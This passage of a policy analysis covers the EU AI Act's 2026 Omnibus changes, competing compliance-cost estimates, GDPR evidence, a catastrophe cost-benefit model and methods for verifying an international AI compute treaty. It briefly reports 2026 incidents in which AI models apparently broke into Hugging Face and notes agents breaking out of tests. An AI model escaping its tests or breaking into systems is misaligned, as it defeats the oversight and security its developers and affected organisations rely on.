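| Registering systems in high-risk areas that a company judges not to be high-risk | Required | Dropped | Required, with less information |
| Duties for models with systemic risk | From 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |

The Parliament approved its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It passed the final text on 16 June 2026 by a smaller margin, 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council approved the text on 29 June. The text took effect on 27 July.

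Machine makers won the largest reduction in overlap. Industry groups such as the VDMA, which represents German machine builders, had lobbied for their members to follow machinery law instead of most of the AI Act. The Parliament wanted to give makers of medical devices, toys and other regulated products the same treatment, but the final law gave it only to machine makers. The Commission must add equivalent AI safety requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

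Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people.

The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban on "nudification" to a scandal over xAI's Grok.

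#### More power over the largest developers

The Omnibus did not relax the duties for the most capable models, and it gave the Commission's AI Office more power over the products that developers build on them. If a company makes both a general-purpose model and a chatbot that runs on it, the AI Office now normally supervises both. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

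For these products, officials can enter a company's European offices, copy its records and question its staff. They can impose a penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily income for each day it refuses to cooperate. The law also requires that the AI Office have adequate resources, though the money still depends on the normal budget process.

During Parliament's debate on the final text, Kokalari told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Michael McNamara, the Irish liberal who led the work with her, said the changes extended some deadlines but kept the Act's structure. His description is more accurate, because most of the Act began to apply on 2 August as planned.

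### Objections to the Omnibus

Some opponents of the AI Act think the Omnibus did too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only bought itself time. She thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. She is right that most companies have gained time rather than lighter duties. A maker of hiring software, for example, will have to do nearly the same work in 2027 as it would have done in 2026.

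Civil society groups criticised the package for weakening protections. In November 2025, 127 organisations, including the digital rights network EDRi, warned of the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Much of their criticism was about proposed changes to data protection law, which the Parliament was still considering separately in June 2026. Europe's data protection authorities supported the aim of simplifying the AI Act. In January 2026, however, they asked lawmakers to keep the duties to register systems and teach staff about AI, and lawmakers kept a lighter version of each.

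The delay also has a lasting effect because the high-risk rules generally don't apply to systems already on sale when the rules take effect, unless the maker significantly changes the design. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling that version to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Under the original date, it would have had to comply from the start.

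Researchers who worry about more powerful AI object to waiting for a different reason. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments will need years to build institutions that can oversee transformative AI, so they must start before such systems exist. This is a strong argument for hiring people who can test frontier models, but it gives little reason to keep duplicate paperwork for industrial robots. Someone could therefore agree with it and still support much of the Omnibus.

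### Which critics accept rules for catastrophic risk

Critics of the AI Act disagree with each other about the most capable models.

| Critic | Ordinary high-risk uses | The most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Cédric O | Pause the EU's law | Agree on common rules with the United States |
| Draghi | Pause the rules | Criticised the compute threshold in 2024, but did not ask for a pause in 2025 |
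| Company heads in 2025 | Pause the rules for two years | Pause the rules for two years |
| Bentley | Write new safety rules for each use | Ignore superintelligence, which is fiction |
| Lee-Makiyama and Lozano Rodriguez | Rely mostly on existing law | Avoid laws aimed at extreme and unlikely risks |
| Valtonen | Cut red tape in general | Test the models and share warnings about them |

O is the clearest early example of someone who opposed the EU's law but took catastrophic risk seriously. He wrote that people should not underestimate AI researchers' warnings, and he wanted the United States to help stop a race to the bottom. His position had a practical weakness, because a European pause would have removed the draft rules while common rules were still only a hope.

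It is consistent to want lighter rules for hiring software and strict ones for frontier models, because the companies are mostly different and the costs and possible harm differ too. Opponents of the frontier duties therefore need an argument other than the burden on a small maker of medical devices. They could argue, for example, that the danger is imaginary or that the required tests don't reduce it.

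### After the escapes of 2026

Valtonen gave her speech after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and she used the incident to argue for more control over AI. She warned that a government can't know whether to trust a model's answers if it can't test the model independently. She wants safety institutes, companies and independent researchers to test advanced models and warn each other about weaknesses. She also suggested building on a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American standards body that could lead to international standards.

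She did not ask for a new European law, however. She thinks existing principles, including those in the UN Charter, are good enough but that governments lack the ability to enforce them. People who want a larger AI Office would agree about enforcement, but many would add that officials need a clear legal right to inspect a model before its developer releases it.

The Commission has also combined the two positions. In 2025 it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, and by late 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had joined the call for mandatory testing of frontier AI.

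Other critics continued to focus on ordinary uses. Raposo published her article on 1 September, weeks after the break-in, and still named overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems as the Act's main problems. Her view is compatible with Valtonen's concern about frontier models, because the break-in is not evidence about whether a company selling recruitment software faces too much paperwork.

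## What European AI rules cost

Nobody knows from experience what the AI Act's high-risk rules cost, because companies don't have to follow them until December 2027 at the earliest. The figures in the debate are forecasts, and most of the well-known ones are based on one study finished in April 2021, the month the European Commission proposed the law.

### The 2021 study

The Commission hired a team led by Andrea Renda of CEPS, a Brussels think tank, to estimate what its planned rules would cost. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) used the Standard Cost Model, a Dutch method for measuring administrative costs. The team listed the tasks each rule would create, estimated the hours each would take, multiplied them by a wage of €32 an hour, and added the cost of outside data, services and extra staff.

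They did this for an imaginary "AI unit", a system that costs €170,000 to develop.

| Requirement | Yearly cost per AI unit |
|---|---|
| Checking training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| **Total** | **€29,277** |

The total is 17% of the development cost. But companies already do some of this work and would get quicker at the rest, so Renda and colleagues expected the extra cost to fall to €18,629, or 11%, by 2025.

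A company may also need a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and get its first product assessed, then €71,400 a year. A company with an existing system would pay €118,000 to €175,000 to upgrade it, then the same yearly amount. Later products would cost much less.

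These numbers look more precise than they are. The €170,000 is based on prices that a few software and marketing firms advertised online. Renda and colleagues reply that only the percentage matters, and they checked their estimates with industry experts. They left out external legal advice and did not estimate the cost of delayed launches, and either cost could be large.

They also assumed that only 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%.

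The European Commission's own cost figures were lower. Its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* puts the one-off cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per application, with €3,000 to €7,500 for verification and €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs. The Commission's internal review board gave the draft assessment a negative opinion before approving a revised version.

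### Where the €31 billion came from

Benjamin Mueller predicted in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He worked at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington.

The first number can be rebuilt from the tables that Renda and colleagues published. Their method comes down to this:

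cost = AI spending × 17% × share of AI covered × share of the work not already done

In the faster forecast of market growth, the EU would spend €66 billion on AI in 2025, and 17% of that is €11.4 billion. The totals below cover 2021 to 2025.

| Assumptions | Fast market growth | Slow market growth |
|---|---|---|
| All AI covered, no work already done | €31.3 billion | €13.6 billion |
| All AI covered, some work already done | €24.2 billion | €10.4 billion |
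| 10% covered, no work already done | €3.1 billion | €1.4 billion |
| 10% covered, some work already done | €2.4 billion | €1.0 billion |

Mueller's €31 billion matches the top left figure, which assumes that every AI system in Europe is high-risk. Lowering that share to 10% reduces the cost by €28 billion. Subtracting the cost of work that companies already do reduces it by less than €1 billion more.

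In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), Renda's team objected to both assumptions and called the result grossly exaggerated. They were right. Their own total is €2.4 billion without certification and €4.4 billion with it, and even the higher figure is only a seventh of Mueller's.

The claim about investment is weaker still. If rules add 17% to the cost of a tenth of AI systems, they add less than 2% to the average cost. A higher cost also doesn't reduce investment by the same percentage. Companies might pass the cost on to customers and cut investment by less, or drop enough projects to cut it by more.

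Mueller defended his work in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). He argued, correctly, that the debate depends on how many systems officials will treat as high-risk. He also said that his figure included the cost of quality management systems, which Commission staff thought misleading to count because most AI companies already had them. The €31 billion matches the tables without that cost, so this defence seems to apply to his estimate that a small business would pay €400,000 for one high-risk product.

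#### How many systems are high-risk

The 10% was itself a guess. Mueller estimated that high-risk sectors made up about 35% of the economy by value, but the Act covers particular uses within a sector. For example, it treats software that grades students as high-risk, but not software that plans a school's bus routes. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) shifted the argument to the draft's definition of AI, which was so broad that it would have covered a lot of ordinary software. Lawmakers later narrowed the definition.

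The best evidence on coverage is probably a 2023 study by appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies use AI. Its researchers classified 18% of 106 business systems as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, but couldn't classify the remaining 40%. With 18% covered, the €2.4 billion becomes €4.4 billion. If every unclear case were also high-risk, it would be €14 billion. The official estimate may well be several times too low, and the uncertainty comes mostly from the law's vagueness.

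#### The €400,000 small company

Mueller's figure for small businesses is close to the study's highest set-up cost plus its yearly cost. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that a cost of this size would cut the profits of an average small or medium-sized company by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a 10% profit margin.

The arithmetic is correct for a company's first year if it has no quality management system. In later years the cost would be €71,400, or 7% of profits. But €10 million is the maximum turnover for a "small" company under EU rules, so a typical small company would lose a larger share of its profits. Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm with 50 staff and no existing system would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year.

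This is a much better argument against the Act than the €31 billion figure, but it is now repeated without its assumptions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) still gives costs of "as much as €400,000" and 17%, four years after Renda's team explained when those numbers apply.

### What the Omnibus is supposed to save

When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, it estimated that the changes to the AI Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year. The higher figure is less than €1 per EU resident. (The "up to €5 billion" by 2029 in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) refers to the whole digital package.)

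The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) calculates the saving, and two items make up nearly all of it. The larger is €223 million from dropping the duty to teach staff about AI. Officials assumed that the duty costs each of the 222,750 EU companies that use AI and have at least ten employees €1,000 a year. They had little evidence for the €1,000. Lawmakers also kept a lighter version of the duty, and if it costs companies as much as the original, the total saving drops to between €74 million and €210 million.

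The other item is €68 million to €204 million from not applying the high-risk rules before technical standards are ready. Here the Commission used a survey of companies that had signed its voluntary AI Pact:

| Expected increase in costs without standards | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| More than 80% | 20% |
| 50% to 80% | 13.33% |
| 20% to 50% | 26.67% |
| Could not say | 40% |

The Commission derived an average increase of 34% from this. That figure results from using the midpoint of each range, treating "more than 80%" as 80%, and counting everyone who couldn't say as expecting no increase. Among those who gave an answer, the average is 57%, which would raise the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. The percentages could have come from as few as 15 respondents.

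The European Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the changes technical (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided. That seems fair, since the estimates leave out the value of any protection people lose during the delay.

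There is still very little evidence of what developers actually do. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched Hugging Face and found few explicit references to the Act. Developers who did mention it mostly wrote about who was responsible for compliance, not how they complied. Hugging Face doesn't show companies' legal costs, but the findings suggest that the Act has not yet created much visible paperwork for people who share models.

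Some critics suspect that official cost forecasts are generally too low. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* reports that chatbots playing compliance officers predicted much higher costs than American officials did. These predictions are guesses rather than measurements, so they are weak evidence that the official forecasts are too low.

### What a frontier developer pays

The Code of Practice gives no cost figure. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, it states only that assessing and reducing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

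The closest thing to a cost estimate predates the Code. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the strictest rules then under discussion for general-purpose models. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it assumed five extra staff working for a little over five months (€644,000), outside evaluations (€410,000), and documentation and quality management (€360,000). The total was €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the developer's estimated €2.0 billion investment. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the share was 1.34%.

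The Future Society wanted stricter rules and used the result to argue for them. Five people also looks far too few in 2026, when developers must worry about agents that break out of tests. A more generous budget might look like this, with every figure an assumption:

| Extra work per model | Cost |
|---|---|
| 40 staff for a year at €400,000 each | €16 million |
| Outside evaluators | €4 million |
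| Testing, 2.5 million chip-hours at €2 | €5 million |
| Better security against theft | €15 million |
| **Total** | **€40 million** |

That is 28 times The Future Society's estimate, but still only 2% of €2.0 billion.

However, the percentage depends heavily on the cost used as the base. The €2.0 billion includes buying the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. At €2 an hour and the chip speed assumed earlier, renting H100s for a single run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about €139 million, and €40 million is 29% of that. The rental figure is too low a base because it leaves out salaries and failed experiments, so the true share probably lies between the two percentages.

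Much of the €40 million isn't a cost of the Act either. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what more than a dozen companies had already promised or were doing, and finds comparable existing practices. If a developer would have done half of the work anyway, the Act costs it €20 million.

Delay could easily cost a developer more than paperwork. If a model would earn €100 million a month in Europe, launching it there two months late would cost up to €200 million, five times the whole budget. Developers should therefore worry more about how quickly the AI Office responds than about how much paperwork it requires.

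### What happened after the data protection law

Forecasts are limited, so it helps to look at the GDPR, an earlier EU law that took effect on 25 May 2018. Voss points out that the Commission had calculated beforehand what companies would save from having one set of rules, but not what compliance would cost them. Economists have since tried to measure the law's effects.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. If both had followed similar trends before the GDPR took effect in May 2018 and the EU then fell behind, the regulation was a likely cause. The paper found that the number of EU deals fell by 17.6% relative to the United States and the average deal shrank by 39.6%.

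The study covers only about four months after the law took effect, when investors may have been waiting to see what it would do. The US tax cuts of December 2017 may also have raised American investment. And the comparison can exaggerate Europe's loss if investors moved money across the Atlantic. If they had put €100 million into each place and then moved €10 million from Europe to America, Europe would have lost €10 million, but the gap between the two would be €20 million.

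For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and in the following quarters the number of new apps fell by half.

Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss did little harm. The missing new apps matter more, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular. Janssen and colleagues used a model of the market to estimate that the GDPR would eventually reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. Although the study has no control group unaffected by the GDPR, since the store is global, and Google also removes apps for breaking its own rules, the timing fits the GDPR well.

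In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer and three co-authors used records from a large cloud-computing provider and found that after the GDPR, EU companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American ones. They calculated that the law had made data about 20% more expensive, though a privacy law is partly meant to make companies keep less data.

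#### How far this carries over to AI

These studies give good reason to expect the AI Act's high-risk rules to stop some small companies from launching products. An app can cost a few thousand euros to make, so even a modest legal bill can prevent its launch. Hiring software costs more to develop, but a small company may still give up on it if the first-year bill is €200,000. Some of the companies Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might avoid regulated AI altogether.

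The percentages don't apply directly to AI, though, because the GDPR covers almost every company that handles personal data, while most AI systems fall outside the high-risk rules. The app study is also a poor guide to frontier models. A developer that can raise €2 billion to train a model won't abandon it over €40 million in compliance costs, although it might delay the European launch.

### Other reasons Europe lags in AI

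Europe was behind in digital technology long before it had an AI law. Draghi's 2024 report attributed much of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to the technology sector, where Europe had missed the growth of the internet.

Draghi's report put the EU's share of the world's venture capital at 5%, compared with 52% for the United States. The shortage hurts frontier developers most because they must pay for so much hardware in advance. The Future Society estimates that a model of 10^26 FLOP would cost €2.0 billion, with chips and other hardware making up 97% of the total.

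Energy prices matter less for training than people often suggest. European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, according to the same Draghi report. But electricity accounts for only €8.7 million of The Future Society's estimate, so tripling its price would add less than 1% to the total. Energy prices matter more for data centres that run models for customers all day, and a slow grid connection can delay a project whatever the price.

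Computing capacity is also scarce in Europe. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%. This gap largely reflects differences in funding, since companies with more money can buy more chips.

Europe's internal market is also still divided. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that the remaining barriers between EU countries were equivalent to a tariff of 44% on goods and 110% on services. A start-up in Lisbon that wants customers in Warsaw must deal with another language, another tax system and different company law. Some of these barriers are regulations, but most of those are national. A single European AI law could even lower the barriers if it replaced 27 different national laws.

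Britain left the EU before the AI Act and has no equivalent, yet its AI companies raised only $4.5 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with $109 billion in the United States, according to Stanford University's AI Index. That is about a fifth as much per person. This suggests that repealing the AI Act wouldn't bring Europe level with America. The comparison can't show the effect of data protection rules, because Britain kept the GDPR in its own law.

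Draghi's report notes that more than 60% of EU companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment, and for small software companies it could be one of the main ones. For frontier models, regulation explains much less of Europe's lag than the billions in missing investment do.

### The benefit missing from the sums

All of these estimates measure what the rules cost. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* observes that most studies of AI regulation, including the one for the EU, calculate only the cost of compliance. They leave out effects such as those on customers' trust, and any harm the rules prevent.

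Officials can ask a company how many hours it spends on paperwork, but nobody can count disasters that didn't happen, and experts' guesses about their likelihood differ enormously. An official who has to defend a number will usually prefer to leave out the benefit of preventing catastrophes, which has the same effect as valuing it at zero.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the yearly chance of a catastrophe, D the damage it would do and r the share of the risk that the rules remove. The expected benefit of the rules each year is:

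benefit = p × r × D

Suppose that 20 developers each spend €40 million a year complying with the Act's duties for frontier models, a total of €800 million. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost the world €10 trillion, somewhat less than the IMF's estimate of the output lost to Covid, and that the rules cut the risk by 5%.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected benefit | Worth €800 million? |
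|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | €50 million | No |
| 0.1% | €500 million | No |
| 0.16% | €800 million | Breaks even |
| 1% | €5 billion | Yes |

People who agree on every compliance cost could still disagree about the law because they differ on the chance of a catastrophe. The rules should seem a bargain to someone who puts that chance at one in 100, but a waste of money to someone who puts it at one in 10,000.

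The other assumptions can change the break-even chance just as easily. It rises to 1.6% if delayed launches raise the cost to €8 billion a year. It also rises to 1.6% if the rules cost €800 million but remove only 0.5% of the risk. Nobody has measured how much risk they remove. If Europeans count only their own losses, perhaps a sixth of the total, the break-even chance at a cost of €800 million is about 1%.

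By contrast, a worse catastrophe would lower the original break-even chance, to 0.016% if the damage were €100 trillion, about a year of the world's output. The method doesn't work for human extinction, because any figure for D depends on how someone values the lives of people who would otherwise have been born.

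## Whether compliance could be checked and enforced

A treaty removes little risk if members can break it unnoticed. Inspectors would need to know where the AI chips are, what they are running and what the resulting models can do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine methods for checking all three. They assume that the violator is a government willing to spend billions of dollars, and they would like verification to make a banned training run take more than 100 times as long.

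### The main methods

The table draws on their estimates and on two newer studies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten checks that officials could introduce within about a year. All the methods have limits, and a determined government could defeat some of them.

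| Method | What it can detect | How ready it is | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and supply-chain tracking | Chips missing from their declared place | Less than a year to set up, but existing chips are harder to trace | Who owns how many chips |
| Inspection of data centres | Missing, extra or altered chips | Ready now | The site's layout and equipment |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large undeclared data centres | Ready now for the biggest sites | Little from satellites; activity levels from power data |
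| Location checks by signal delay | Chips that have moved far away | Prototype exists | A chip's rough location |
| Devices in or beside chips | Banned kinds of computing | Several years away | Potentially little, if both sides trust the device |
| Re-running parts of a training run | False training records | Needs more research | Code and model files, unless a trusted site protects them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false statements | Ready now | Whatever the staff know |

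#### Registries and inspections

New chips are the easiest to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart. Officials could record each chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to a data centre. Older chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. If each performed like an H100, a million chips working together could in about a month reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in the proposals for a ban. Nobody has evidence that such a cluster exists, but because one is possible, a treaty would depend heavily on a good initial count.

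Inspectors then check that the registered chips are where the owner says they are. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 5% of a large site's registered chips were missing, a sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. If only 1% were missing, they would need to sample about 300 for the same chance of finding one.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest two cheaper alternatives to a visit. An auditor could direct staff through the building by live video, or demand that the owner send a particular chip to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. They consider the second method more effective. It should also cause little disruption, since operators already replace faulty chips.

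Countries have accepted intrusive inspections before. According to AMC Insights (2026), 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But inspectors can miss what a country doesn't declare. Avellar and Grunewald note that nuclear inspectors, who relied heavily on visits to known facilities, failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s.

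Military data centres are even harder to monitor. The commentary on the MIRI draft in If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII* suggests less invasive monitoring for sensitive sites, because armies and intelligence agencies may refuse inspectors altogether. That would make the agreement easier to sign, but its weakest checks might then apply to some of the most dangerous projects.

#### Satellites and electricity

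Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. This method becomes unreliable for data centres with fewer than about 10,000 H100s; that many chips need roughly 10 megawatts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this limit comes from a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

By one cited estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres are above that size, and between 10,000 and 30,000 are above a hundredth of it. An international agency could plausibly examine the first group one by one, but examining the second would require far more staff.

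Electricity records help show which sites are busy, but not what the computers are doing, because climate simulations, like AI training, use a lot of power for long periods. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

#### Location checks and other devices

A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a server at a known place. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Avellar and Grunewald report costs of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have tried a basic version on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the company is developing its own.

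The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act, a proposed US law, "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could implement the rules, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has no written confirmation, and Nvidia did not comment. The bill would also accept periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, sensibly objects that audits should instead be random or at very short notice.

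Location checks don't reveal what a chip is computing. H100s already contain counters that record their operations, but engineers designed these to find faults, not to catch a government that controls the hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely.

Scher and Thiergart describe a faster option, in which a small secure processor sits beside an existing chip in a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimate that the device would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Each government would have to believe the other had not hidden a backdoor in it.

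Another proposed method needs no access to a developer's code. Operators would divide chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users in text but could not exchange data quickly enough to join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and networking equipment by eye. But the same limit might block permitted services that send images or video.

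*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a whole data centre and the outside world. This avoids the need to trust every chip inside, but it would not detect chips a country had not declared.

#### Training records and model tests

A developer could save copies of its model at intervals during training and record the data used in each interval. Inspectors would pick some of those intervals at random, repeat the training and compare the results. If the results matched, the chips probably did what the developer claimed. Inspectors could then subtract the confirmed work from the total the chips could have done, to see whether enough capacity remained for a secret run.

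This method requires a data centre that both countries trust, because the code and model files are extremely valuable. Scher and Thiergart think that in some future conflicts this information could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Lawfare describes a possible cryptographic solution, in which one country runs an agreed program on its private data and proves that the answer is correct without revealing the data. But Ansari reports that the strongest proofs of this kind need too much computing to cover a large training run.

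Similar protections could prove that a safety test used the real model. A secure area of the chip would run only code that both sides had approved, and inspectors would confirm that the tested model matched the one in use. The result would be authentic, but the test might still miss a dangerous ability. Verification is therefore further advanced for chips than for dangerous abilities, which worry people most.

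#### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal information that machines don't record, such as a project's purpose or the existence of another site. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective across a wide range of rules. The UN brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also includes whistleblower protection among its main verification mechanisms and warns that companies' own reports can't replace outside checks.

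Interviews are especially important for checking the MIRI draft's limits on research, since an experiment may need too few chips to be detected by monitoring them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible ways to check such limits. But interviews work poorly where employees fear prison, and a foreign inspector who questions a scientist may learn secrets unrelated to the treaty.

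### What eight proposals include

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals by the task each performs. The number in brackets after each measure shows how many of the eight proposals include it.

| Task | Common measures | Less common measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent misuse of monitored chips | On-site inspectors (7), short-notice inspections of suspicious sites (7) | Re-running declared work (3), moving chips into monitored sites (1) |
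| Keep new chips under monitoring | Location registry (7), production tracking (6) | Inspections of chip factories (3), caps on chip production (2) |
| Find hidden chips | Satellites (6), power monitoring (5), whistleblower protection (5) | Signals intelligence (2), monitoring researchers' jobs (2) |

They conclude that the proposals pay most attention to the first task. This partly reflects how they counted, because they divide the first task into 15 kinds of measure and the third into only eight. On average, a measure for either task appears in nearly four proposals. Their conclusion holds more strongly for two plans, Aguirre's proposal and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which include none of the listed measures for finding hidden chips.

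That is a serious gap, because Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. For the other two tasks, officials can, as a last resort, cut the power to a monitored site or stop production at the few factories that make advanced chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten make purely technical judgements. They don't consider whether a government would allow either step, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

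### How independent checks combine

Several mediocre checks can add up to a good one. Suppose satellites, inspections and whistleblower reports each miss half of all violations, and that a failure of one has no effect on the others. The chance that all three miss the same violation is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or one in eight

Together these detection methods catch 87.5% of violations, but in practice their failures would often have a common cause. If a country keeps everyone away from a military region, for example, inspectors can't visit and few workers may be willing to talk.

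The next table covers a case in which each check still misses half of all violations, but some violations can't be detected by any check.

| Violations in the shared blind spot | All three checks miss | Six such checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 24.2% | 20.2% |
| 40% | 40.3% | 40.0% |

Doubling the number of checks helps a lot when they are independent, but very little when they all miss many of the same violations. Negotiators should therefore prefer adding one check of a different kind to adding several more of the same kind.

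In the game between two rival states described earlier, mutual restraint scored 3. With no penalty for violations, detecting 87.5% of them early would deter a government that valued an undetected lead at less than 17. If monitoring had a 20% blind spot, that limit would fall to about 9.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the three checks wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, about 14% of them will trigger at least one alarm. For 1,000 innocent data centres, that means about 143 unnecessary investigations. Avellar and Grunewald recommend running cheap location checks continuously and sending inspectors only when something looks wrong or the risk is high.

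### Responses short of force

Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish measures that block a violation from those that punish it, comparing the first to deducting tax from wages and the second to collecting unpaid tax later. A chip that needs a regularly renewed licence belongs to the first kind. Ansari describes a design that would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. The design would work on chips a country already owned, but few governments would let foreigners switch off their data centres.

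Refusing to sell a violator more chips is politically easier but slower, since the violator could keep using its existing chips for years. It would also work better against China than against the United States, because the United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips. China could instead put pressure on the United States by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, as it did in 2025.

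A government can generally refuse to trade with another unless it has promised otherwise. Members of the World Trade Organization have made such promises, but the organization's rules contain an exception for essential security interests, and governments dispute how far it extends. A chip ban may still be the best lawful way to put pressure on a country that never joined the AI treaty, since that country has not breached it.

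Against a member that cheats, the others have more options:

- **Suspension of rights.** The treaty could take away a violator's vote or its share of the benefits. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.
- **Suspension of the treaty.** After a serious breach, the other members can unanimously suspend the treaty for the violator. If the breach radically changes everyone's position, as it might in an AI race, any member can suspend its own duties.
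- **Countermeasures.** An injured state can temporarily ignore another obligation it owes the violator, such as one under an aviation agreement. It must normally give warning first, keep the response proportionate and not use force.

Suspending the treaty is a weak remedy if the aim is to prevent catastrophe, because the members that had complied would then start racing too.

The UN Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions, as it did against Iran in 2006 after nuclear inspectors reported its case. But the United States and China are both permanent members and can veto any order against themselves. Other countries could still impose their own sanctions on either, at considerable cost to their economies.

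Another proposal is to punish individuals. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that governments consider treating researchers' deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity. A court would need very clear evidence of intent, since the same research could have an innocent purpose.

### What international law says about force

The UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against other states. The two main exceptions are self-defence and force that the Security Council authorises. A state may also consent to foreign military action on its own territory.

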